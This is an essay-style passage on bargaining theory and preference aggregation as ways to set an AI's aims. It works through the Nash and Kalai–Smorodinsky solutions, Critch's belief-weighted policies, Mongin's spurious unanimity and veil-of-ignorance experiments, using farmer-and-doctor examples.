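In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the utilities Nash gave them, Bill keeps only the box and Jack only the hat. Bill gives up things worth 8 to him and gets things worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up things worth 4 to him and gets things worth 9, a gain of 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product.

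Suppose we multiply all of Jack's utilities by twenty. The new numbers represent the same preferences, and every product of gains is twenty times as large, so the Nash solution still selects the same swap. It therefore needs no interpersonal comparison. It does need a disagreement point, because moving that point changes the gains that we multiply. A planner who added the new utilities instead would give Jack everything, including all of Bill's things, because the choice that maximizes a sum depends on the units. Moving the zero point of either person's utilities would not change that choice.

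### One set of options, two disagreement points

Suppose the farmer and the doctor can share the settlement's machinery to get utilities a and b, respectively, for any a and b that satisfy a² + b² ≤ 100. The efficient deals then lie on a quarter circle. Either person could have 10 if the other got 0.

If both get 0 without a deal, they maximise ab. Since (a − b)² is never negative, 2ab is never more than a² + b², which is at most 100. So ab is at most 50, and it reaches 50 when each gets √50, or about 7.07.

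Now suppose the farmer has a plough and could get 6 alone, while the doctor would still get 0. They maximise (a − 6)b, where b = √(100 − a²). At the maximum, the derivative is zero:

√(100 − a²) − a(a − 6)/√(100 − a²) = 0

Multiplying by the square root gives 100 − a² = a² − 6a, or a² − 3a − 50 = 0. The positive solution is a = (3 + √209)/2, about 8.73, which makes b about 4.88.

The possible deals haven't changed. The farmer gets more only because of what would have happened if the talks had failed. The farmer gains less from the deal than the doctor does (2.73 against 4.88), but starts higher and finishes with more.

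### Other solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with a condition called monotonicity and showed that the resulting four axioms lead to a different solution. Suppose new options leave the farmer's best possible result unchanged, but let the doctor get at least as much as before at every level of the farmer's utility. Monotonicity requires that the doctor not end up with less.

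The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the available deals are (0, 10), (10, 0), (7.5, 7.5) and lotteries between them, and failing to agree gives (0, 0). The Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). If a new deal worth (10, 7) becomes available, the most the doctor could get rises for almost any payoff the farmer might insist on. But the Nash solution moves to (10, 7), so the doctor's payoff falls from 7.5 to 7.

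Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both people get the same fraction of their largest possible gain. In the last example, each gets about 7.69, so the doctor gains from the new deal. In the circle example, when the farmer can get 6 alone, the farmer's largest possible gain is 4, from 6 to 10. The doctor's is √(100 − 36) = 8, because the farmer must be left with at least 6. Each gets about 64 per cent of their largest possible gain, so the farmer's utility is about 8.57 and the doctor's is about 5.15. The solution shares a weakness with range normalisation, because an extreme option that nobody expects to choose can increase one person's largest possible gain and so change the deal.

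The philosopher David Gauthier reached a similar rule by thinking about concessions. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he wanted to show that purely self-interested people would have reason to accept moral rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes his principle of *minimax relative concession*. Each person first claims the most they could get from cooperating. They then choose the deal that minimises the largest fraction of their claimed gain that anyone has to give up. With two people this gives the same result as Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, so in the circle example both concede about 36 per cent. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing the problem as a bargain and instead imagined cooperators who don't want to leave any joint benefit unused, and who make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible.

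Another rule gives the two people equal gains, but it does not satisfy the axiom about zeros and units, so it requires a common scale for their utilities. All these rules give the same result when neither person has an advantage.

| | No deal gives (0, 0) | No deal gives (6, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7.07, 7.07 | 8.73, 4.88 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, Gauthier | 7.07, 7.07 | 8.57, 5.15 |
| Equal gains | 7.07, 7.07 | 9.40, 3.40 |
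| Sum with equal weights | 7.07, 7.07 | 7.07, 7.07 |

In this example, the choice between bargaining rules matters less than the farmer's plough.

### How people actually bargain

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived his solution from a model of the negotiation itself. In the version he published in 1953, each person makes a demand. If the two demands are compatible, both people get what they asked for. Otherwise they get the disagreement point. Any pair of demands that exactly uses up what is available is stable, because a person who asked for more would lose the deal and a person who asked for less would leave some of it unclaimed. But if people are slightly unsure which demands are compatible, only demands close to the Nash solution remain stable.

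In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein studied two people who take turns proposing how to split a prize, when each round of delay multiplies its value by a factor δ, which is less than 1. The proposer only has to offer what the other person could get by refusing and making the next offer. If the proposer keeps a share x, then 1 − x = δx, so x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent. As the two become more patient, the split approaches the Nash solution, which here is half each.

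Experiments with people have not consistently supported any of these models. The Nash solution was the most common agreement, but the average agreement differed from it, and some people settled on terms that were easy to understand and good for both sides.

Under the models, cautious people can also get less. Suppose the farmer and the doctor divide 90 sacks of grain and get nothing if they fail to agree. The farmer's utility is the number of sacks the farmer gets. The doctor dislikes risk and has a utility equal to the square root of the number. The product of their gains in utility is highest when the farmer gets 60 sacks and the doctor 30. That may be a fair prediction of how a timid person would bargain with a bold one, but the doctor's dislike of risk is a strange reason for an AI to give the doctor less food.

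### Partners who could build their own machines

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations that could deploy one very powerful AI together, and a couple who buy a household robot. If either nation finds the terms unattractive, the two will build separate, competing systems. With no shared system, it is pointless to ask whose values it should serve. A race would also leave each nation less time to make its system safe. Since people often abandon difficult negotiations, Critch wants to make bargaining over an AI's behaviour easier.

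He looks for policies that nobody could change to benefit one party without harming the other. If the parties share the same beliefs, every such policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights can miss deals that both would prefer. Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a dry spring and the doctor thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a flood. They jointly own ten sacks of grain, and each cares only about how many they get. They could take five each, but if the farmer gets all ten in a dry spring and the doctor gets all ten in a flood, each expects nine.

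Critch proves that an efficient policy must evaluate each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs. It must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to whatever the machine observes. If the farmer and the doctor start with equal weights and the spring is dry, the ratio of their weights becomes nine to one. The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them in response. Both would gladly sign, because each expects to win the bet. But the loser may regret the deal once the other party has most of the weight, and the deal may not last if the loser can still withdraw.

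Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that an AI serving everyone impartially is politically infeasible. The developers who could realistically build one have no incentive to, because they need investors and must obey the governments of the countries they work in. The attempt would also concentrate enormous power, and the creators' own values would probably take priority. They add that no single system could efficiently work out and satisfy the preferences of all humanity, an objection economists had already made to central planning.

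One proposal is to have people negotiate norms for each kind of system instead of aggregating their preferences. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should serve its user without harming others. People can agree on norms like these even if they would never agree on a ranking of all possible outcomes. If they can't agree, and the systems hardly affect outsiders, each party can run its own. Disagreement is more dangerous when one party's system can seriously harm others.

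Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' political argument is persuasive about impartial planners, but it also applies to negotiated norms. A developer with no incentive to serve everyone has little incentive to negotiate with people who can't buy its products, regulate it or get in its way. They favour standards that no one affected could reasonably reject, rather than ones that are only mutually beneficial, and call for democratic institutions to help set them. That would protect weaker people, but developers would have to accept limits that might not be in their own interests.

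### A bargain among everyone alive

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defended a much larger bargain in an online discussion in 2021. She is not a utilitarian and doubts that many people are. She thinks a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves, because it could use their atoms to make minds that feel more pleasure. She would actively oppose a project to build one if there were a half-decent alternative.

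She wants terms that are acceptable to her, to the key stakeholders, and to the vast majority of people if they think carefully and argue honestly. The terms should also miss as few mutual gains as possible and be obvious enough for people to converge on. She calls terms acceptable if they are much better than extinction and not bad enough to make anyone start a war or an AI race for something better.

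Kosoy's disagreement point is the death of everyone, since she assumes everyone will die if nobody builds an aligned AI. Each person therefore gets something they consider at least as good as dying. That is a weak guarantee for someone whom millions of people hate, because the Nash solution might leave them with a life only slightly better than death. Kosoy thought Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution would do better, because it maximizes the smallest share of their possible gain that anyone gets.

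She later suggested two bargains in a row. In the first, the AI modifies each person's utility function to treat everyone else's experiences as already ideal. A farmer who wants the builder to go hungry then gains nothing by interfering with the builder's meals. The result of this bargain becomes the disagreement point for the second, which uses people's full preferences. The farmer can still offer the builder something in return for going hungry, but the builder can refuse and keep what the first bargain provided.

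People in these bargains could gain by lying. If the farmer claims that a tolerable deal would be worse than death, the others may offer more. Kosoy suggested giving everyone an equally capable AI lawyer, so that skilled negotiators would have no advantage. A critic replied that the lawyers would have the same reason to bluff as their clients, and if enough of them bluffed, there might be no deal. Kosoy agreed that the solution was not very satisfactory. A few people may also have such extreme preferences that no good deal suits everyone. Her two-stage version reduces this problem, but she might still need to limit some people's influence, and the discussion produced no principled rule for deciding whose.

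### Simulated agreement

Real negotiations are too slow for most decisions, so Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI estimate what people would agree to. Contractualism is the view that the right principles are those people would agree to under suitable conditions. One way they make this precise is to define the ideal agreement as the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over not cooperating, which extends Nash's formula to any number of people.

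In *virtual bargaining*, the AI models what each affected person wants and simulates their negotiation. To save effort, it could instead ask what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way, or follow a rule that people have already agreed on. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 pm. If all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, an AI that understands the purpose of the ban would allow the party.

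The AI also has to decide how much effort a decision deserves. Levine and colleagues would have it choose the method with the highest value of

expected product of the gains − cost of the method

Nash's solution is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on the scale used for each person's utilities. Subtracting the cost gives that up, so somebody has to fix a scale before using this formula. For example, doubling the numbers that represent the doctor's preferences doubles the product but leaves the cost unchanged, so a slow simulation could become worthwhile just because somebody chose a different unit.

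Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models, using 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when it can't reach the collaborator who owns it. In 120 easy cases, obeying the usual rule led to the same answer as imagining a negotiation. In the other 120, the hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it normally protects.

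Models prompted to apply rules wrote little and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Those prompted to simulate bargaining were nearly perfect on both but wrote the most. With a third prompt, the models chose between the two methods based on the stakes and how unusual the situation was. They usually applied rules to the easy cases and simulated bargaining more often for the hard ones, which gave a compromise between accuracy and length. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from this prompt. Models that simply gave an answer were also reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard cases.

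The near-perfect scores show that language models can follow instructions to reason in this way. But Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and took the ideal agreement as the correct answer, so the scores are not independent evidence that the resulting decisions are right, or that the people concerned would have agreed to them.

### Threats and fair starting points

Suppose the farmer and the doctor are dividing 100 sacks of grain, and each wants as many as possible. If each would have 20 without a deal, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. Now the farmer threatens to burn the doctor's store if the talks fail, which would leave the doctor with nothing and the farmer with 15 sacks. The disagreement point becomes (15, 0), and the Nash solution gives the farmer 57.5 and the doctor 42.5. The farmer has gained 7.5 sacks without burning anything. Nash's later theory lets both people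 choose their threats before they bargain.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, objected that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a principle of justice". If people know their own positions when they choose principles, arbitrary facts about wealth and strength bias the result. Behind his veil of ignorance, nobody knows which terms would favor them, so nobody can hold out for better ones. Since everyone reasons from the same information, we can consider the choice of one person picked at random. Rawls accepted that such people "have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense", which is how he prevents threats from affecting the terms.

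A defender of bargaining can answer that wages and many other everyday terms already depend on what each side could do without the other. If morality is supposed to benefit everyone as they actually are, Rawls must give a reason for ignoring their differences in power. This is a good reply in the case of the plough, but not in the case of the burnt store, because the doctor would have been better off if the farmer had never been there.

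In Gauthier's theory, people know their own talents and possessions, but they may not start the bargain from a position they reached by making others worse off. He called this restriction the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. In the circle example, if the farmer's 6 comes from ploughing unclaimed land, it counts as part of the starting point, and Gauthier's rule gives the farmer about 8.57 and the doctor about 5.15. If it comes from seizing the doctor's well, the two bargain from (0, 0) and each gets 7.07. Gauthier argued that this restriction serves people's interests, because people coerced into an agreement have little reason to keep it later.

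Critics reply that the proviso is itself a moral rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if contractarians need such rules before anyone bargains, it is unclear what the agreement adds. John Thrasher made a similar complaint in 2014 about the assumption that the parties are symmetrically placed, and Johanna Thoma defended that assumption in 2015.

A bargain from a fair starting point is also usually hypothetical, since real people bargain from their actual circumstances. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in 1975 that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all. Gauthier answered that the imagined bargain is a way to find out what reason requires, and doesn't bind people as a signature does. An AI that relies on virtual bargaining needs a similar answer, because the people it models haven't consented to anything.

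Starting from a fair point can also remove bargaining's main practical advantage, which is that each party has a reason to agree. Suppose the farmer did seize the well and can get 6 without a deal. The farmer still has a reason to accept terms of 7.07 each. But if the seizure gave the farmer 8, the farmer would do better by refusing. The same is true of Critch's nations if one is far ahead, and telling that nation its lead is unfair won't make it sign. An AI that already controls all the land and stores could impose the fair terms, but then it wouldn't need the farmer's agreement.

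Even a fair starting point may do nothing for someone with nothing to offer. If the builder is too ill to work, the farmer and the doctor lose nothing by making a deal without the builder. The proviso stops them from harming the builder but doesn't give the builder a share of what they produce. Critics of contractarianism, such as Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, have raised this problem for severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. People who are not yet born can't bargain either.

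## Whether aggregation and bargaining differ in kind

Someone who sees only what the AI does for the farmer and the doctor may be unable to tell whether a planner set its aims or the two people bargained over them, because for every efficient deal, there are weights that would have led a planner to the same outcome. People who regard aggregation and bargaining as two descriptions of one thing can start their argument from this theorem.

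### The weights behind a deal

A deal is efficient if nothing else available would be better for one person without being worse for another. Draw each available outcome as a point, with the farmer's utility on the horizontal axis and the doctor's on the vertical. Because the two can agree on lotteries, the points form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An efficient deal lies on the region's upper-right edge. No point of the region is better for both people, so some straight line through the deal separates the region from all the points that would be. That line has the equation

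w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = c

where neither weight is negative. Every available outcome lies on the line or below it, so none has a weighted sum above c. The deal's own weighted sum is exactly c, so a planner with these weights could choose it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove a version of this for the policies of a machine that acts for two people, and the argument works for larger groups too.

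For the Nash solution, each person's weight is proportional to

1 / (uᵢ − dᵢ)

or one divided by that person's gain over the disagreement point. To see why, suppose the farmer and the doctor consider a lottery with a small chance t of some other outcome (v₁, v₂) and otherwise the Nash solution (u₁, u₂). The product of their gains would change, as a fraction of its size, by about

t × [(v₁ − u₁)/(u₁ − d₁) + (v₂ − u₂)/(u₂ − d₂)]

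The Nash solution has the highest product, so the expression in square brackets can't be positive. With the weights above, that expression is also the difference between the weighted sums of the two outcomes, so no other outcome has a higher weighted sum.

In the circle example, when the farmer has the plough, the Nash solution gives the farmer a gain of 2.73 and the doctor a gain of 4.88. The reciprocals of these gains are 0.367 and 0.205. Scaled to add up to 1, they give weights of about 0.64 for the farmer and 0.36 for the doctor. A planner who used these weights would choose the same deal without knowing about the plough. An impartial planner would use equal weights and give each of them 7.07.

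Multiplying each person's gain by their weight gives 1.75 for both. So in units that make the weights equal, the Nash solution gives both people the same gain and produces the largest total. It looks like a planner's rule with its own way of putting utilities on one scale. It in effect divides each person's utility by the gain they end up with, rather than by their range, as range normalisation does.

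This redescription proves less than it seems to, because it works for any efficient outcome. A farmer who seized everything would also maximise a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 for the farmer and 0 for the doctor, and hardly anyone would call that combining their preferences. A planner also needs the weights before choosing, but the Nash weights depend on the gains in the final deal, so nobody can work them out without first solving the bargaining problem. Any difference in kind must lie in where the weights come from and how they change with events.

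### Where the weights come from

The farmer's utility counts for almost twice as much as the doctor's because the farmer owns a plough, not because anyone has judged that the farmer matters more. An impartial planner who used the same weights could not justify them to the doctor by citing the plough, and would instead need a reason about how people ought to count.

The political philosopher Brian Barry drew this contrast in *Theories of Justice* (1989). Under what he called justice as mutual advantage, fair terms are those that self-interested people would accept, given what each could do without the others. People keep to the terms because doing so benefits them in the long run. Gauthier's theory is of this kind. Under justice as impartiality, fair terms are those that people could accept without anyone relying on bargaining power, and people keep to them because they want to act in ways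 they can defend to others. Barry favoured impartiality and thought Rawls had mixed the two.

In practice, the sources of the weights overlap. Range normalisation sets them mechanically, without judging how much each person should count. In reward models, whose preferences count depends partly on who happens to sign up as an annotator. An impartial objective can also result from negotiation, since the people with the power to build the AI have to agree to install it. Yudkowsky's reasons for giving all of humanity a say in coherent extrapolated volition are also mixed. They include fairness, not being a jerk, and the practical benefits of cooperation, according to an essay in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

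So we can learn more from what happens after the weights are chosen than from who chose them and in what mood. Decent people might begin a bargain with equal weights, and a careless planner might begin with weights that nobody could defend.

### New threats and new options

Suppose the farmer gets better and better ploughs, while the deals that the farmer and the doctor could make together stay the same.

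| Farmer's utility with no deal | Nash solution | Weights that match it | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07, 7.07 | 0.50, 0.50 | 7.07, 7.07 |
| 6 | 8.73, 4.88 | 0.64, 0.36 | 7.07, 7.07 |
| 8 | 9.35, 3.55 | 0.72, 0.28 | 7.07, 7.07 |

The plough affects the outcome of bargaining but not the impartial planner's choice. In the last row, the farmer gets less under the planner than he or she could get alone, and so would leave if free to do so.

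Only a change in what happens without a deal cleanly separates aggregation from bargaining. A change in the available deals is a poorer guide, because aggregation can respond to it too. Range normalisation did so when somebody added pigs to the possible uses of the field. And when a new deal worth (10, 7) lowered the doctor's payoff from 7.5 to 7 under the Nash solution, a planner with equal weights would also have switched to that deal, because it raises the sum from 15 to 17.

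Fixed weights don't protect an AI from threats, though. Suppose the AI is dividing 100 sacks of grain, and each person's utility is the number of sacks they end up with. The farmer threatens to burn 20 of the doctor's sacks unless the farmer gets 57. If the AI can't prevent the fire, total utility is 100 when it gives in and 80 when it refuses. An AI that adds utilities case by case gives in, so the farmer gains from the threat without any change in weight. The AI could avoid this by guarding the grain or by being known never to give in, but impartial weights don't provide the power or reputation it would need.

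### A party with nothing to offer

Barry objected to mutual advantage mainly because it leaves out people like the builder who is too ill to work. Suppose there are 90 sacks of grain to share. The farmer and the doctor each get utility equal to the square root of the number of sacks they receive. The builder gets half as much utility from the same number of sacks, because the illness makes it harder to benefit from food.

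If the farmer and the doctor can make a deal without the builder, they take 45 sacks each. A planner who adds the three utilities with equal weights gives 40 to the farmer, 40 to the doctor and 10 to the builder. The planner includes the builder but gives the builder the fewest sacks, because the builder gains the least utility from each sack. Amartya Sen objected to this feature of utilitarianism in 1973. A positive weight therefore doesn't guarantee a decent share.

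Now suppose a deal is valid only if all three sign it, and each gets nothing without a deal. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives everyone 30 sacks because it does not depend on the scale of the builder's utilities. The builder does better under this bargain than under the impartial planner.

How the builder fares under bargaining therefore depends on whether the others need the builder's consent. This question doesn't come up when two people own everything between them. In a larger group, somebody has to decide who gets a veto, and giving one to a person the others could safely ignore is already an impartial decision. Levine and colleagues made that decision when they defined the ideal agreement by the product of everyone's gains, as did Kosoy when she proposed a bargain among everyone alive. Critch's two nations, by contrast, need only each other's consent.

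### A party that loses its power

Suppose the farmer and the doctor agree on (8.73, 4.88) and the plough then breaks for good. If they can renegotiate, the doctor will ask for 7.07 each and get it. If they have built weights of 0.64 and 0.36 into the AI and can't change them, the AI will go on giving the farmer 8.73.

So a bargain can protect people who lose their power, provided the machine adopts the terms as its own aims and follows them whether or not anyone can still enforce them. From then on, it behaves like a planner with fixed weights. But the terms also preserve an advantage after its source has gone, whereas an impartial planner would have given the farmer 7.07 from the start.

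Carlsmith describes an attitude that doesn't depend on the terms of a bargain. He thinks being nice involves responding directly to other people's preferences, so the fact that someone doesn't want to die is itself a reason not to kill them. He discusses a thought experiment in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens whose values he disliked. Fridman agreed that he wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out. He would have been strong enough to get away with it, so no bargain would have protected the aliens.

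In another of Carlsmith's examples, a group of law-abiding people mainly want to use their own money to make paperclips. They are cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and through honest trade they gradually become more powerful than all other groups combined. They still respect their neighbours' lives and property. Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the universe's resources became paperclips, but he regards this as a very different kind of loss from the group killing everyone and taking their property.

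Niceness in this sense also differs from adding up preferences. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism, which would only combine everyone's preferences, partly because of what it implies about sadists and agents that want only paperclips. An AI that maximises a sum of preferences might also kill someone whose preferences it gives positive weight if enough others would gain. Carlsmith wants certain boundaries around people's bodies, property and private lives, but admits that nobody has a settled account of where they lie. He also argues that any reasons for including all of humanity in coherent extrapolated volition plausibly apply to AIs that matter morally, even if their values differ from ours.

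Boundaries and tolerance also have practical value because they save resources that people would otherwise lose in conflict. But a party that no longer fears conflict may have little use for those savings. The difference between valuing others' preferences and merely trading with them then matters most to the people on the weaker side.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

The two procedures can also differ when power is equal. Critch and Russell give an example in which the parties are perfectly symmetrical.

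Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By her own probabilities, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27 by his. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

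Critch and Russell then consider a robot that looks at the cake and chooses the division that maximises a weighted sum of the two people's expected utilities, with a fixed weight r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. If r is below one third, the robot gives Bob everything. If r is between one third and two thirds, it splits the cake, and if r is above two thirds, it gives Alice everything. The colour makes no difference, because neither person's utility depends on it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two divisions tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two people would still expect at most 20. So no such robot can give both of them an expected 27.

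Critch and Russell rule out only robots that keep the same weights on people's expectations after learning the cake's colour. Fixed weights do select the bet if the robot applies them to whole policies before anyone has seen the cake, using each person's own probabilities. With equal weights, the bet then scores 27 and an equal split scores 20.

To carry out the efficient policy, the robot has to shift the weights towards whoever predicted the colour better, as in Critch's work on shared machines. Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 1.5.

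The robot acts as if it doesn't know whether it lives in the world Alice imagines or the one Bob imagines, and would serve only Alice if it lived in hers and only Bob if it lived in his. The starting weights are the probabilities of the two worlds. When the cake turns out red, the probability of Alice's world rises from 50 to 90 per cent. This is the same arithmetic a person would use to revise a belief in light of evidence, but here it changes how much the robot serves each owner.

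Small disagreements can add up over time. Suppose the farmer thinks each spring has a 60 per cent chance of being dry, the doctor thinks it has a 40 per cent chance, and both treat the springs as independent. If seven of the next ten are dry, the ratio of the farmer's weight to the doctor's becomes (0.6/0.4)⁷ × (0.4/0.6)³, or about five to one. The doctor now counts for less than the farmer because of bad weather predictions, despite needing as much food as before.

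### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Alice and Bob both want the bet, so an AI that obeys the Pareto principle has to prefer it to splitting the cake. But they want it for reasons that can't both be good. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that such agreement has no moral force.

In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a rich and fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest want it because they expect it to bring small conveniences and leave that way of life alone. An international organisation would pay for the bridge. Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat the people's agreement as a reason to build, because each group's case for the bridge undermines the other's. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*.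 It can arise even among rational people if they disagree about both the facts and what they want, and the two disagreements cancel out.

These cases are common. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and have opposite preferences between two outcomes, they will agree on how to rank infinitely many pairs of options, but for opposite reasons.

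They also cause Harsanyi's theorem to fail when beliefs differ. Suppose a planner must have one set of probabilities and one utility function and also obey the Pareto principle. Under some technical conditions, a planner who obeys the weaker form of the principle, which covers only cases where everyone strictly prefers the same option, must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. The planner can't satisfy the stronger form at all.

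In the cake example, if the planner thinks the probability of red is p, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30p and Bob's is 30(1 − p). These add up to 30 whatever p is, while splitting the cake gives a total of 40, so with equal weights, no single belief about the colour makes the bet worthwhile. The planner could prefer the bet to an equal split only if its weight for Alice and its probability of red were both above two thirds, or both below one third, which means siding with the same person on both values and facts.

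In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) keep the planner but limit the Pareto principle to choices on which everyone has the same relevant beliefs. The planner's utility function is then a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. If the planner gives Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight, it considers red and green equally likely. At those probabilities the bet is worth 15 to each of them, so the planner splits the cake.

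In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) accept a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify it for everybody. Ordinary trade passes this test. When Bill and Jack swapped their belongings, they had different tastes, and tastes can't be mistaken. The bet on the cake fails because Alice gains from it only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third.

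A planner can reject the bet without settling on one probability. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes an approach by Danan and colleagues that lets society hold a range of beliefs, each a weighted average of individuals' beliefs. The paper also develops a companion condition for building such a range. In the cake example, every probability in the range would lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and splitting the cake gives the higher total at all of them.

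Averaging beliefs has its own problems, since people may disagree only because they have seen different things. Mongin imagines an urn with few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without telling the other its colour. Someone who drew a white ball thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other did too, and so a 10 per cent chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. If both report that an even number is unlikely, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even, although both people think it probably isn't. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the restricted Pareto principle, which can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know.

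If Alice and Bob had only seen different evidence about the cake, talking to each other might have removed their reason to bet. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities can't disagree once each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob still disagree once they know all this, so the two must have started from different probabilities. Critch and Russell suggest that future systems might help the parties share information first, perhaps in return for a change in the weights.

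A defender of bargaining can grant that either Alice or Bob must be badly wrong and still settle the bet. The defender can say that they knew each other's beliefs, the cake was theirs, and an agent who overrules them because it thinks it knows better isn't serving them. A planner responsible for how people end up would worry that one of them will get nothing whichever colour appears. The defender's answer is convincing for cake, but much less so for a settlement's winter grain, where the loser goes hungry.

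Unequal power can't explain this disagreement, because Alice and Bob are in the same position and both procedures treat them alike. The difference between the procedures here is whether people's advance consent can justify an outcome that no single view of the facts supports.

### Bargaining behind a veil

A veil of ignorance might remove the difference between aggregation and bargaining. The people behind it can't favour themselves, but they still choose terms for their own sakes, as bargainers do. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes Rawls's parties as neutral and mutually disinterested, meaning that none of them tries to help or harm the others.

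Put the farmer and the doctor behind Harsanyi's version of the veil, where each has an even chance of turning out to be either of them. Each now values a deal (a, b) at (a + b)/2. If they fail to agree, each expects 3, which is half of what the plough would bring its owner. They can go through the motions of Nash's theory and maximise

((a + b)/2 − 3)²

but among the deals worth making this is highest where a + b is highest, at 7.07 each. The plough has no effect because it improves both people's prospects equally. They also have nothing to bargain about, since they rank every deal in the same way. One of them could choose for both.

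The same is true behind Rawls's veil, although he expected the choice to protect the worst-off. Both theories keep only one part of the bargain, the idea that each person would accept the terms for their own sake, and the terms no longer depend on who could walk away.

The economist Ken Binmore kept much more of the bargain in *Natural Justice* (2005). He thought that real people use something like the veil to settle everyday disputes, starting from the existing state of affairs with its inequalities of power. No outside authority enforces the result, so anyone it disfavours can demand another round behind the veil. Binmore argued that terms will last only if they give people equal gains over the starting point, measured on a scale set by their society's customs. If the numbers in the circle example are already on that scale, the farmer with the plough gets 9.40 and the doctor 3.40. Binmore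 expected a utilitarian result like Harsanyi's if there were an outside enforcer. He also thought that a society's scale would drift over time until the supposedly fair terms matched those of an open bargain.

Whether people behind a veil are bargaining depends on what else the theorist leaves in place. Binmore's farmer, unlike Harsanyi's observer, can use the plough to get better terms, because the starting point includes it and nobody can force the farmer to accept less.

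### Experiments with a veil

Researchers can test whether real people choose differently behind a veil. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, in fields ranging from very sparse to very dense. The other three members were computer players, though in most of the studies participants thought these players were human. An AI assistant could help with the harvest, and participants earned a bonus for each tree in their own field.

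The participants chose one of two principles for the assistant, either to help the players in the poorest fields or to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players in the richest fields. About half of the participants knew which field they had when they chose. The others chose behind a veil, learning their field only afterwards. The table compares the odds of choosing to help the worst-off in the two conditions, so a ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high behind the veil.

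| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7–37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5–4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played a live game | 2.2 (1.2–4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4–16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

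*How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee's (2023) blog post for their company, DeepMind, describes the preference for helping the worst-off as consistent across all five versions. The paper is more cautious about the fifth, where participants saw charts of the outcomes but no description of the principles. In the other four, the words "most disadvantaged" may have prompted some of the effect.

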